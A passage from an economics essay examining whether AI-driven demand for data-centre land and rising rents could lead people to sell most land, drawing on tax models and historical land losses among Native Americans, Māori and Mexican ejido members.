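Jacobs lists other refused offers, including one of $80 million in Wisconsin and one of $15 million to a Pennsylvania farmer, who sold a conservation easement instead. Such stories may make refusals seem more common than they are, because rejecting a fortune makes national news and farmers who sell may be under contract to keep quiet. Ryan Nowak, who sold 65 acres in Port Washington and regrets it, says he signed papers that stopped him discussing offers with his neighbours.

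Counties record sales but not offers, so only the developer knows how many owners it approached. The 96 families in Salem Township all sold, but that figure includes only those who reached the end of the process. The Wall Street Journal account mentions reluctant owners and says there were fewer holdouts once the offers became concrete, but it doesn't say how many remained. Owners also change their minds, as Bare did, so the share who refuse would depend on when a researcher asked.

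No survey or dataset appears to show how landowners respond to offers from data-centre buyers. Tom's Hardware cites an Emerson College poll in which opposition to nearby data centres rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026, and a Gallup poll in March that put it at 70 per cent. Neither poll measured whether people would sell their land for $60,000 an acre. The Farmer's Exchange's *Rural Americans Worried About Data Center Impacts* (2026) reports a university survey of consumers about their concerns. AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026) reports another, of farm managers, on how far energy and data-centre projects had spread.

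A developer's contact list, with each offer and the owner's final answer, would show how often owners refuse to sell. Without one, a researcher could take the first map of a planned site and check county records to see which parcels later changed hands. This method would still miss owners whom the developer never approached because it expected them to refuse.

### How much land is involved

Jacobs reports a projection that new data centres will need about 40,000 acres worldwide over the next five years, roughly double the area now in use. The world has about 12 billion acres of farmland, of which about 4 billion grow crops and the rest is mostly pasture. The projected demand is about one acre in 300,000 of this farmland. If every new data centre were built on cropland, they would need about one acre in 100,000 of it.

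The projection looks low. The two Salem Township deals, Port Washington and Mason County add up to about 10,700 acres, so three communities account for more than a quarter of the projected world total. This may be partly because companies buy much more land than they build on. Vantage owns 1,644 acres in Port Washington, but its campus will cover 672, according to Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*. Even if the projection were ten times too low, the land would amount to 0.003 per cent of the world's farmland.

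Other changes in land use are far larger. OKDIARIO's *A Kentucky mother and daughter rejected $26 million* cites official figures showing that American farmland shrank by 20.1 million acres between 2017 and 2022, to 880.1 million. That loss is 500 times the five-year projection for data centres worldwide. Breakthrough Journal's *Why Land Use Is the Dumbest Argument in the Data Center Fight* adds that American farm output has more than doubled since 1948, while the area of crops and pasture fell by about a fifth. It makes a good case that data centres do not threaten the food supply now.

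Data centres' tiny share of land today is weak evidence about the distant future if AI demand keeps multiplying, because small areas can grow quickly. If 20,000 acres are in use today and companies add 40,000 in five years, the total triples. If it kept tripling every five years, data centres would cover 1 per cent of the world's present farmland in about 40 years, and all of it about 20 years later. However, five years of projected growth is no basis for a 60-year forecast.

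Data centres also need land to generate their power. The solar farm in the previous section averaged 200 kilowatts per hectare. At that rate, running the 2.2-gigawatt Mason County site at full power would take 11,000 hectares of panels (about 27,000 acres), nine times the area that Meta is buying. Gas and nuclear plants need much less land.

### Paying for connections and permission

Data-centre buyers care very little about the soil. The Real Deal compares Amazon's purchase in Virginia with the 2016 sale of the W.T. Waggoner Ranch in Texas, which it puts at $725 million. The ranch covers 560,000 acres, so its buyer paid about $1,300 an acre, and Amazon paid nearly 2,900 times that.

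Salem Township already had the transmission lines and substations that data centres need, which serve a nuclear plant and a gas-fired plant. PhillyVoice's *Amazon gets zoning approval for massive data center campus in Luzerne County* (2024) reports that Amazon, the first to arrive, said it had chosen the area partly for those plants. Without that equipment, a developer might wait years for a connection, with expensive computers idle or not yet ordered.

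Permission to build also affects the price of land, even when the soil is unchanged. David and Marilee Kiliti of Salem Township once went into debt trying to build a large hog barn on their farm, but neighbours objected and the local government passed an ordinance against it. In September 2025 the township created a special zoning district of nearly 3,980 acres for data centres, and the Kilitis' land sold for about $20 million. (The Wall Street Journal reports more than $22 million for 89 acres, while the county records cited by Willis show nearly $17.8 million.)

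In Northern Virginia, Stanley Martin won approval for data centres in November 2023 and then spent two years defending it in court. Amazon completed its purchase of the land soon after the case ended. A farm in Woodbridge had no such approval, so a buyer would risk being refused a rezoning. Its owners listed it at $50 million when it was worth about $2 million, but their agent now plans to lower the price, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M*.

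It is hard to tell how much of the premium comes from grid access and how much from permission to build. Stanley Martin bought before the rezoning and sold during a boom, so its profit reflects both permission and rising demand. Either way, the high prices are mostly location rent and do not yet show that land in general is becoming scarce. New permits should lower the premium, as new power lines would.

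Governments are making permits scarcer. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 500 American jurisdictions have restricted data centres, and that New York paused permits in July 2026 for projects of 50 megawatts or more. Each restriction keeps some land out of the market but may raise offers for land where building is still legal. Blake Hurst, a Missouri farmer and former head of the state's farm bureau, publicly invited developers to bid for his land after a county about 40 miles away halted a project.

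### Higher power prices for people who sell nothing

Data centres compete with households for electricity as well as land. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 13 states and Washington, DC, and its territory includes Northern Virginia and Salem Township. It holds auctions in which power-station owners promise to have capacity available in a later year, and customers pay for those promises through their bills.

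The price for the year from June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt per day. It rose to $269.92 the following year and $329.17 the year after that. The December 2025 auction set it at $333.44 for the year from June 2027. The last two prices were the highest a temporary cap allowed.

Suppose a household uses 2 kilowatts when the grid is busiest. Its share of capacity cost about $21 a year at the 2024 price. At $333.44 it costs about $243, an increase of more than $18 a month if the utility passes on the whole amount. The owner of an old power station receives more than 11 times as much for the same capacity, and that gain is a rent in Ricardo's sense.

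Data centres are not the only cause. Old plants have closed, and PJM has changed how it judges the reliability of those that remain. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the $47 billion cost of the last three of these auctions to existing and forecast data centres.

Evidence from actual bills is more reassuring. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024. After inflation, average prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew faster. Much of a utility's cost is for wires and equipment it already has, and higher sales spread that cost over more units of electricity.

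Both findings can be right. The Berkeley figures end before the first large jump in PJM's capacity price reached customers in June 2025, and they cover all growth in demand, not only data centres. Extra customers lower everyone's share of the cost while the grid has spare capacity, but raise prices when it needs new plants and lines faster than companies can build them. Virginia's legislative auditors similarly found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centres were paying roughly what it cost to serve them, but that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

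Increases of that size would hurt poorer households but would not price most people out of their homes. Governments can also partly decide who pays them. New Jersey and Virginia are considering rules to stop data centres from passing the cost of their extra power on to other customers, according to Mountain West News Bureau's *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (2026). The article also describes a Yale survey in which 74 per cent of respondents said they would support data centres more if developers helped to offset their electricity costs.

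## If rents rise, will owners sell?

Many owners would sell, though higher rents also give them a reason to keep their land. As a family's acre gains value, the family gives up more money by keeping its vegetable garden. But the gain also makes the family richer, so it can afford a bigger garden. Economists call the incentive to sell the substitution effect and the incentive to keep land the income effect. They can't tell from theory alone which is stronger.

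### How much land an owner would keep

An owner whose only wealth is 100 acres of land might, at today's price, keep 30 acres, sell 70 and spend the money on other things. If the price of land rises while other prices stay the same, how much he keeps depends on σ, his elasticity of substitution between land and other goods. It measures how easily other goods make up for having less land. The estimates near 2 in the section on rents are for production, and a person's σ may be different.

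If σ is the same at every price, and land costs p times as much as at the start, he keeps this share of his land:

k = 0.3 · p^(1−σ) / (0.3 · p^(1−σ) + 0.7)

The formula is simple because land is the owner's only wealth, so the share of his wealth that he puts into land equals the share of his acres that he keeps.

| σ | Kept at the starting price | At 10 times the price | At 100 times the price |
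|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 58% | 81% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |

When σ is 1, the two effects cancel out and no offer changes how much land he keeps. When σ is 2, he keeps less than half an acre and becomes very rich. When σ is 0.5, he keeps most of his land, because selling a few acres now pays for everything else he wants.

A single σ oversimplifies real land. An owner would probably give up a back field much more readily than the ground under his house. If he has 100 acres and insists on keeping one to live on, he will keep that acre at any price, but people will have lost the other 99. His decision also depends on how widely land prices rise. Selling is easy if only land near power lines gains value, because he can buy a similar farm forty miles away. If all land becomes more expensive, he has nowhere cheap to move to.

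How much land a family sells also depends heavily on its other wealth. Suppose a family has $300,000 of land and $700,000 in savings and shares. If σ is 1, they want to keep 30 per cent of their wealth in land whatever its price, so they sell none today. If their land rises tenfold to $3 million, their total wealth is $3.7 million, and 30 per cent of that is $1.11 million, enough for only 37 per cent of the land. They would sell nearly two thirds of it, because their savings and shares have not kept up with the price of land.

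If their savings and shares also rise tenfold, they go back to keeping all of it. This is a reason for people to own shares in AI companies, but a limited one, because with σ at 2 the same family would keep only 14 per cent, even if it were ten times richer in everything.

### Rents can soar while land prices stand still

In the price formula R/(r − g), the discount rate r is roughly what a buyer could earn on other capital. With r at 5 per cent and rent growth g at 3 per cent, the farm acre's $1,000 rent gave a price of $50,000.

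Suppose AI raises the rent to $10,000, expected rent growth to 10 per cent and the return on capital to 30 per cent. The price is $10,000 divided by 0.20, which is still $50,000 even though the rent is ten times higher. These figures might roughly describe an economy growing by 20 per cent a year. Investors in robots and data centres could earn very high returns, and if the elasticity in production is 2 and growth comes from adding machines, rents rise only about half as fast as output, or about 10 per cent a year.

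The price is unchanged, but staying now costs ten times as much. Before the boom, a family could have earned $2,500 a year by selling and investing the $50,000, while the land rose in value by $1,500 a year. Staying therefore cost $1,000 a year, exactly the farm rent. During the boom, the $50,000 would earn $15,000 a year elsewhere and the land gains $5,000, so staying costs $10,000 a year.

So a high return elsewhere is a reason to sell even if nobody raises the offer. Returns might also rise before rents do. At the boom's rates, the price of land still renting for $1,000 would fall to $5,000, and owners in a hurry to buy AI shares might sell very cheaply. Once growth slowed and the old rates returned, a rent of $10,000 would support a price of $500,000. Owners who still had land might therefore get the largest cash offers after the fastest growth had passed.

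### Most land is not somebody's home

The calculation of how much an owner keeps applies to people who enjoy their land. An investor holds land for the income, so the lowest price it will accept is roughly what the future rents are worth to it, and it sells to anyone who values them more. A pension fund that owns farmland may even have a duty to its members to take the better offer.

Residents own little of the land. About two thirds of American households own their home, but most plots are small. In *Who Owns England?* (2019), Guy Shrubsole estimated that homeowners hold about 5 per cent of England, companies about 18 per cent, and the aristocracy and gentry about 30 per cent. Tenants work roughly 40 per cent of American farmland, and landlords who do not farm own about four fifths of that. The federal government owns about 28 per cent of the land in the United States. In China, urban land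 belongs to the state and most rural land to village collectives, so individuals can't sell it outright.

Many people own nothing to sell. In *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a GovAI seminar transcript, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that "something like half" of Americans own no shares or land. His remark is imprecise and hard to reconcile with the number of homeowners.

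If attachment protects only the places where people live, AI companies could buy most of the land in many countries without any family selling its home. Funds, companies, landlords and governments would then decide whether to sell. Governments can refuse any price for as long as voters want them to, but they also need revenue, and Fairfax County has already sold land to a data-centre developer.

Family farms lie in between. In a column for Barchart, the commodities analyst Darin Newsom writes that if a developer offered him $40,000 an acre, he would sign at once. He also describes a slower way for land to reach the developer. Farmers turn down the offer, their children take jobs elsewhere, and the family eventually sells to a corporate farm for much less. The corporate farm then sells to the developer at the high price. Newsom objects that the family misses out on the money. The problem for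 the human preserve is that later owners may not share the family's attachment to the farm.

### Letting the land instead of selling it

An owner can also lease the land to an AI company and keep the title. The company can then use the land only until the lease ends. Solar developers commonly rent farmland this way for decades.

How much this costs the owner depends on the same rates that set the price. If capital returns 5 per cent a year and rents grow by 3 per cent, the next 30 years of rent make up about 44 per cent of the acre's value, and the right to have the acre back afterwards makes up the other 56 per cent. At the boom's rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the next 30 years of rent make up more than 99 per cent, and the right to get the acre back accounts for only about $330 of the $50,000 price.

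So in a very fast-growing economy, an owner who insists on a 30-year lease gives up almost nothing, and the company has little reason to hold out for the title. Leasing therefore seems a cheap defence against sale, but the owner has equally little financial reason to insist on it. An offer of $400 for the title at the start of the lease would be more than it was worth at those rates, and the person who loses by the deal may be the owner's grandchild.

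### What attachment is worth

People often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to a random half of their subjects and then ran a market in mugs. In one experiment, the median owner would not sell for less than $5.75, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25. The gap persisted even when subjects could learn from repeated trading.

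Franciosi (1996) warns that comparing buyers and sellers does not by itself prove that ownership changes how people value things. Sellers also start out wealthier than buyers, because they already have a mug. To account for this, Kahneman and colleagues ran another experiment with a group of "choosers", who could take either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers faced the same choice as sellers but did not yet have a mug. Choosers valued the mug at $3.12 and sellers at $7.12, so the difference in wealth can't explain most of the gap between buyers and sellers.

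Selling a mug is very different from selling a farm, and there is little field evidence. In a 2001 study of flats for sale in Boston in the 1990s, David Genesove and Christopher Mayer found that owners who faced a loss on what they had paid asked for more than other owners did. The effect was about twice as strong among owners who lived in their flats as among investors. That supports treating residents and investors separately, but AI demand would mostly offer owners a gain, so this reluctance might not appear at all.

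Even if the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices for mugs carried over to land, it would delay sales more than prevent them. A seller who asks two and a half times what a buyer would pay would sell after about ten years if offers grew by 10 per cent a year. Some owners hold out for much more, such as those in Kentucky who turned down eight to ten times the local price of farmland. Whether such land stays unsold in the long run depends on whether its owners would refuse any offer, and whether their heirs would too.

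### One per cent a year

Small yearly sales add up, but the result changes a lot if people get back even a little land. In the table, people sell 1 per cent of their remaining land each year, and the share of AI-held land they get back varies.

| AI-held land that returns each year | Human share after 100 years | After 300 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 12% | 9% |
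| 0.5% | 48% | 34% | 33% |

How much land returns to people hardly matters over one century but matters more than anything else over three. Some would surely come back, because companies go bankrupt, leases end, and data-centre developers already buy more land than they build on. Better chips or power from orbit could also leave whole sites without a use.

But a bankrupt company's land goes to the highest bidder, which may be another AI company. People will buy land back only if their incomes keep up with those of the companies bidding against them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which AI systems control their own capital and respect human property. People keep saving and investing, but their share of all capital approaches zero because the AI economy grows much faster. The model leaves out land,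 but if it is right about capital, people would have less and less chance of outbidding AI buyers, and the rate of return in the table would fall over time.

Inheritance also favours the buyers, because a human owner's heirs may prefer cash to land, while a company can hold a site for centuries.

Assuming a steady 1 per cent rate of sale could be too pessimistic, because the most willing owners sell first and those who remain are more reluctant than average. Suppose the owners of a fifth of the land sell only 0.1 per cent a year and everyone else sells a little over 1.2 per cent, so that the average starts at 1 per cent. After 300 years people still have 17 per cent of the land, rather than the 5 per cent they would have at a steady rate. This holds only if heirs inherit the reluctance to sell. If each generation's heirs are no more attached to their land than anyone else, the rate of sale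 returns to the average.

Owners would also need a reason to keep selling. In the earlier example of an owner with no other wealth, he sells 70 acres and then stops if σ is 1. If σ is 2, he sells more each time the price rises, and once he has little land left, a 1 per cent rise in price leads him to sell about 1 per cent of what remains. He would therefore sell slowly if prices rose by 1 per cent a year. If they rose by 10 per cent a year, they would be more than 100 times as high after 49 years, and he would have 0.4 per cent of his land left.

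### Tax as pressure to sell

An owner who wants to stay may still be unable to pay the tax. Ordinary property tax falls on both buildings and land, while a land value tax falls only on land. Many economists favour taxing land because, as the Lincoln Institute's *Property Tax* explains, a tax can't change the amount of land. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Georgism Work?* reports a related claim by followers of the nineteenth-century reformer Henry George, that landlords can't pass the tax on to tenants. A landlord already charges what the site will fetch, and the tax doesn't make the site scarcer.

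A land value tax lowers the price of land, because a buyer will have to pay the tax too. At a yearly tax rate t, the price becomes R/(r − g + t). At the AI company's yearly rent (R) of $50,000, with a return (r) of 5 per cent and no expected growth (g), the family's acre is worth $1 million without the tax. A 2 per cent tax reduces that to about $714,000 and adds a yearly bill of about $14,300. By not selling, the family also gives up about $35,700 a year in interest. Staying therefore costs the family $50,000 a year, the same as without the tax.

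So the tax does not make staying more expensive overall, but it turns some of the income the family gave up by staying into a bill it must pay in cash. It also takes some of the wealth that let the family resist selling. If the tax took the whole rent, an owner would be in the same position as a tenant. The family with $700,000 in savings, and land that has risen tenfold to $3 million, could then afford only 7 per cent of that land, compared with 37 per cent without the tax.

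Some proposals come close to this. Kumhof, Tideman and Hudson model a reform with an annual tax of up to 20 per cent of land value, which would raise 55 per cent of all tax revenue and let the government abolish income taxes. They find large gains in output and welfare. With r − g at 5 per cent, a 20 per cent rate would take four fifths of the rent.

Governments can protect residents from rising property taxes. They can exempt part of a home's value, limit how fast its taxable value rises until the owner sells, or cap the bill at a share of income. They can value farmland by what it earns from farming, as Wisconsin does. Many also let older owners postpone the tax until they sell or die, but this works badly in a boom unless the government charges much less than the market rate of interest. With a 2 per cent annual tax, interest at 30 per cent and land values growing by 10 per cent a year,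 the unpaid tax and interest would exceed the value of the land in about 14 years.

These reliefs also cost other people money. Progress and Poverty's *So You Want to Abolish Property Taxes* criticizes Texas for using sales-tax and oil and gas revenue, which came from all Texans, to cut property taxes for homeowners alone. The state could have sent every citizen an equal rebate. In an AI boom, such relief would help the family on the acre at the expense of tenants, who are in greater danger of losing their homes.

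Some families could protect themselves from rising tax bills by owning shares. If the bill grows by 10 per cent a year and shares return 30 per cent, a fund worth five times the next bill can pay the tax forever. If the bill grows by 3 per cent and shares return 5 per cent, the fund has to be worth fifty times the next bill. A boom with very high returns makes the tax easier to bear for anyone who bought shares early, but it doesn't help people who had no savings to invest.

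### Paying the money back

The government could also return the revenue to residents. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and private landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal annual payment.

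Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15 per cent for the tax's effect on values. A 2.5 per cent annual tax on the remainder, shared among 250 million adults, would give each roughly $13,500 a year. The 15 per cent looks low for land. Under the price formula, a 2.5 per cent tax cuts prices by a third if r − g is 5 per cent. It cuts them by only 15 per cent if r − g is about 14 per cent, a level that would already mean an AI boom.

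If assessors still valued the acre at $1 million, the family would owe $25,000 a year and its two adults would receive $27,000 in total. That would leave them $2,000 ahead, but more than half of the payment would be in shares, which they might have to sell. If the acre were worth $2 million, they would be $23,000 short. Most of the payment would come from the tax on companies. The land tax alone would provide each adult with about $5,100, enough to cover the tax on some $200,000 of land.

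An equal payment thus protects people whose land is worth about the average or less. It offers much less protection to a family whose acre has become very valuable because someone wants to build a data centre on it. Altman's plan could even spread the problem, because if enough sales in an area came in far above the official estimates, the government would raise the assessed value of every other property there.

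The payment can prevent forced sales, but it doesn't make selling less attractive. The family receives its $27,000 wherever it lives, so by selling it saves the $25,000 tax and keeps the whole payment. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against their future payments, because otherwise the fund would not spread wealth for long. Growiec and colleagues say the same about shares that governments give to everyone, but neither they nor Altman applies the reasoning to land.

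Altman told the GovAI seminar that his economic and policy ideas were "probably bad" and that people should take his technological predictions more seriously. William Gale, the tax economist who joined him, liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried about administration and avoidance. People might move their money into gold, art or yachts. Land cannot be moved, which is one reason Growiec and colleagues think it is a good thing to tax. They also cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income. If land's share is that small, even a tax on all its rent could not replace most people's wages.

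More recent plans rely less on land. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, that would pay its returns to American citizens. Any such payment helps with a tax bill as long as it grows as fast as the bill. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their own income. If they succeeded, the forced sales could begin.

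### A tax that lets anyone buy

Under ordinary American ownership, which lawyers call the fee simple, owners can refuse to sell for as long as they like. *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025) describes critics' objection that owners can use this veto to block transfers of land to more valuable uses or make those transfers more expensive. For anyone who fears losing the Earth by sale, the same veto is a safeguard.

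*Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) proposes replacing the owner's veto with a tax that the economist Arnold Harberger first suggested. Owners would declare what their property is worth, pay 5 to 10 per cent of that amount each year, and have to sell to anyone who offered the declared price. They would risk losing the property if they declared too little and pay extra tax if they declared too much.

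Suppose a house is worth v to its owner, she declares a price p, and the chance that somebody buys at that price during the year is q(p). With a tax rate of t, her expected gain for the year is

q(p) · (p − v) − t · p

If she declares exactly v, she neither gains nor loses from a sale. Raising the price by a dollar would then earn her q(v) dollars a year on average, where q(v) is the yearly chance that someone who values the house more comes along. It would also add t dollars to her yearly tax, so she has no reason to change her declaration if t equals q(v). A summary of *Radical Markets*, a later book by Posner and Weyl, gives this as the best tax rate. At lower rates, owners ask for more than the property is worth to them, and at much higher rates they neglect repairs and improvements.

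This rule would work badly for residents in an AI boom. Once companies are ready to outbid almost any household, a higher bidder is almost certain to appear within a year, so the rule would raise the tax just when families most need it to be low. Even a fixed tax of 7 per cent, the rate that a hostile review from the Cato Institute attributes to the book, would be hard on the family. It would reduce the company's top offer for the acre from $1 million to about $417,000. To keep the acre, the family would have to declare more than that and pay at least $29,000 a year in tax on land that a farmer would rent for $1,000.

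Posner and Weyl respond to the worry about owners who are attached to their property but short of cash. They doubt that strong attachments are common, and expect them to become rarer as people get used to a looser kind of ownership. They also say prices would fall by half to three quarters, so more people could afford to buy. A 10 per cent tax that cut values by two thirds would cost only a little over 3 per cent of the old value. Insurers could pay the tax in return for part of the gain if the owner later sold, or cover owners against rising local prices.

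The arithmetic is right, but 3 per cent of a million dollars is still $30,000, and an AI boom can raise the value of the acre without raising the family's income. Insurance also works best when prices rise in some places and fall in others. If AI demand raised prices nearly everywhere, insurers would face all the claims at once, unless they had invested heavily in land or AI companies.

Interfluidity's *Tax price, not value* discusses a similar tax, under which an owner can choose how certain she is to keep her property, "but she must pay for that." It leaves open whether everyone should have the right to buy at the declared price, or only the state. The difference is large for land, because if only the state could buy, the family would no longer have to outbid every AI company, though it would depend on the state not to resell the acre to one.

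## What happened when communities could sell land to richer buyers?

Native Americans and Māori lost most of their remaining land within about fifty years of their governments converting it into individual holdings that outsiders could buy. Members of Mexico's communal farms have been able to take private title to their plots since 1992, but they have sold only about 5% of the land. Only the Mexican owners mostly had a free choice. The American and New Zealand governments took much of the land themselves, and the owners who did sell were often in debt and badly paid. These histories are therefore poor evidence about how people respond to a generous price, but better evidence about which rules make land easy to lose.

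### Native American reservations, 1887 to 1934

Before 1887, tribes held most reservation land in common, and no member could sell a piece of it to a settler. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations into private plots, or allotments. Heads of household received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80 (Dippel, Frye and Leonard 2020, *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*). The government was to hold each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the holder couldn't sell it and local governments couldn't tax it. The holder would then receive a "fee patent", which gave full ownership, including the right to sell and the duty to pay tax.

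Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to both FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* and the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. In NADP's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), the historian E. A. Schwartz gives a slightly lower figure for 1887, 136.4 million acres, and warns that some local officials sent in the previous year's statistics.

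Most of the lost land had never belonged to an individual. Once the eligible members of a tribe had their allotments, the government declared the rest of the reservation "surplus".

| How the land left Native ownership | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Surplus land that tribes ceded to the government | 38 |
| Surplus land that the government opened to settlers | 22 |
| Individual allotments | 26 to 30 |

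The figures for surplus land come from nativeland.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, which cites a 1935 report. The figure for allotments is the total loss minus the surplus land. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the total loss at more than 86 million acres, and others put it at 90 million. The government allotted nearly 41 million acres to individuals, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so roughly two thirds of the allotted land had been lost by 1934.

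The loss of the surplus land is weak evidence about willing sale. Under the Dawes Act, the government was to negotiate with tribes, but in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land without their agreement. Settlers got some of the land without any payment to the tribe. When a sale raised money, Congress decided how to spend it.

The allotments are closer to the example of the family with an acre to sell. Congress soon weakened the 25-year ban on selling them. From 1902, heirs could sell land they had inherited, and the Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior issue a fee patent early to anyone he considered "competent". In *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, McMillen (2025) quotes a government agent at Crow Creek who pointed out that asking for a patent was itself a sign of incompetence, because a holder could use trust land in all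 the same ways without paying tax on it.

In 1907 and 1908 the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, approved nearly every application. It found in 1908 that 60 per cent of the people with fee patents had already lost their land. At the previous section's rate of 1 per cent a year, owners would take 91 years to lose that much.

Many later owners did not apply for their fee patents. Between 1906 and 1920, officials issued more than 32,000 patents covering 4.2 million acres, and McMillen estimates that they issued about 10,000 of these without the owner's consent. From 1917, the policy was to give a patent automatically to anyone with half or less Native ancestry. Local officials also committed fraud. At the Otoe agency, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply, then charged them for the paperwork.

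A patent made the land taxable, and many holders had little cash. Some mortgaged their land to pay the tax and lost it when they fell behind on the loan. Others lost it in a tax sale or sold it before that could happen. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who had not wanted her patent, said in 1928, "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land." Cato Sells, the commissioner who had issued most of the patents, admitted in 1920 that owners often sold for too little and that many became homeless.

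Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe in Idaho rejected their patents and refused to pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeals court largely sided with them, ruling that officials could not end an owner's tax exemption without the owner's consent. The ruling could have helped thousands of others, but Charles Burke, the next commissioner, held that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had waived their rights. By his own account, most people had mortgaged or sold their land.

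None of these sources separates the 26 to 30 million acres into willing sales, tax defaults and fraud. nativeland.info counts about 3.7 million acres sold under laws that required official approval, and the fee patents of 1906 to 1920 covered another 4.2 million. Much of the rest was probably in Oklahoma, where Congress divided the land of five large tribes under separate laws and lifted many restrictions on sale in 1908.

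Demand for land also influenced which reservations the government divided. NADP describes how the economist Leonard Carlson compared two statistical models of those decisions. One assumed that officials acted as guardians of the residents, and the other assumed that they chose the reservations most valuable to settlers, speculators and merchants. The second model fitted the record better. This matters for the fourth condition in the first section, that no institution stops the sales, because a protection may be most likely to fail where buyers most want the land.

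The land that tribes kept fits the same pattern. Wilson's tables in *Indian Land Problems / Land Planning Report* show that Arizona had 18.7 million acres of reservation land in 1934, more than a third of all that remained in the country. Tribes still held almost 99 per cent of the Arizona land in common, and nearly all of it was forest or grazing land. Common ownership may have protected it, but settlers also had less use for it.

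### Māori land and the Native Land Court

Māori kin groups traditionally held land in common. After the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, only the Crown could buy it from them. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, private buying began in 1863 and a nationwide system of land courts began in 1865.

Māori had lost land even when only the Crown could buy it. A buyer with no competitors can offer very little, and in 1848 the Crown paid £2,000 for about 13.5 million acres of the South Island. By the mid-1860s it had bought nearly the whole island.

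Most of the land still in Māori ownership was then in the North Island. Historians usually estimate that Māori held about 80 per cent of that island in 1860, 40 per cent in 1890 and 27 per cent in 1910, a fall from roughly 23 million acres to under 8 million. *The Role of a Māori Land Court Judge* (Fox 2020) attributes the loss of most Māori land to Crown purchases, war, confiscation and the court, but doesn't give acreages for each. The Crown confiscated about 3 million acres in the 1860s and later returned some of it, so most of the land Māori lost in the North Island changed hands through purchases.

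The court replaced customary rights with written titles, which at first could name at most ten owners. Hundreds of people might have rights in a block, but the law treated the ten as its owners and let them sell it. RNZ (2022), the public broadcaster, links this rule to the sale of the Heretaunga block in Hawke's Bay, where several of the ten were in debt and buyers dealt with them one at a time. From 1873 the court listed every owner instead. This protected people whom the old titles had left out, but a buyer could still buy shares one by one and then ask the court to mark off his portion of the land.

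Proving ownership could put people in debt. Te Ara's *Problems with the Land Court* lists survey charges, court fees, and the cost of food and lodging in the towns where the court sat. If people stayed home, the court could award their land to rival claimants who attended. Some families therefore borrowed against their land or sold part of it to pay for the hearing. Survey debts led to land sales much as property tax did on American allotments.

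Crown agents also paid some claimants before the court had decided who owned the land. In submissions to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, Mokai Patea Claims (2021) argue that these early payments prompted many of the applications to the court. They also describe people living for months in remote places while their cases continued. This is one side's account, but if it is right, one person who took an advance could draw everyone else into court.

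Owners might sell even if nearly all of them wanted to keep the land. Suppose 100 people own equal shares in 1,000 acres. A buyer persuades 40 of them to sell, and the court marks off 400 acres for him, including the road frontage. The other 60 keep 600 acres but have no easy way to reach the land. If they must also give up 60 acres to pay for the survey, each is left with 9 acres of worse land instead of 10 acres of better land. Anyone who expects this has a reason to sell early, as depositors hurry to withdraw their money from a bank that may fail.

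This can happen without threats, and even at good prices. An AI company could make every co-owner of a block a separate offer on the same day. The Salem Township owners avoided this problem by bargaining as a group, though they still sold.

The New Zealand case fails as a comparison in other ways. Many Māori owners had just lived through a war with the government that ran the court, and they had to go through that court to get a secure title. A family that already has a secure title can ignore an AI company's offer without spending anything.

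### Mexico's ejidos after 1992

Mexico had already broken up communal land once, in the nineteenth century. According to Assies, liberal laws privatised village land, and its concentration among a small number of owners helped to bring about the revolution that began in 1910. Later governments gave large areas back to rural communities. Much of this land went to ejidos, communal farms with their own legal standing, whose members work individual plots and share forest and pasture. Members could pass on their plots but could not legally sell them.

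A constitutional reform in 1992 ended the redistribution of land and allowed ejido members to convert their plots to private title. A government programme called PROCEDE first mapped and certified the plots. Two thirds of those at an ejido's assembly then have to vote to let members take full ownership, and each member has to apply separately. When an owner later sells, relatives, other members and the ejido have the first chance to buy. Members can't convert their shares of the forest or pasture to private title.

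Little land has left the ejido system so far. *Land Concentration in Mexico after PROCEDE* (de Ita 2006) reported that members held seven tenths of the land for common use. In a later article, de Ita estimated from registry data that about 5.3 million of 105 million hectares had been sold since 1992. Meanwhile, the number of ejidos and similar communities grew by more than a thousand.

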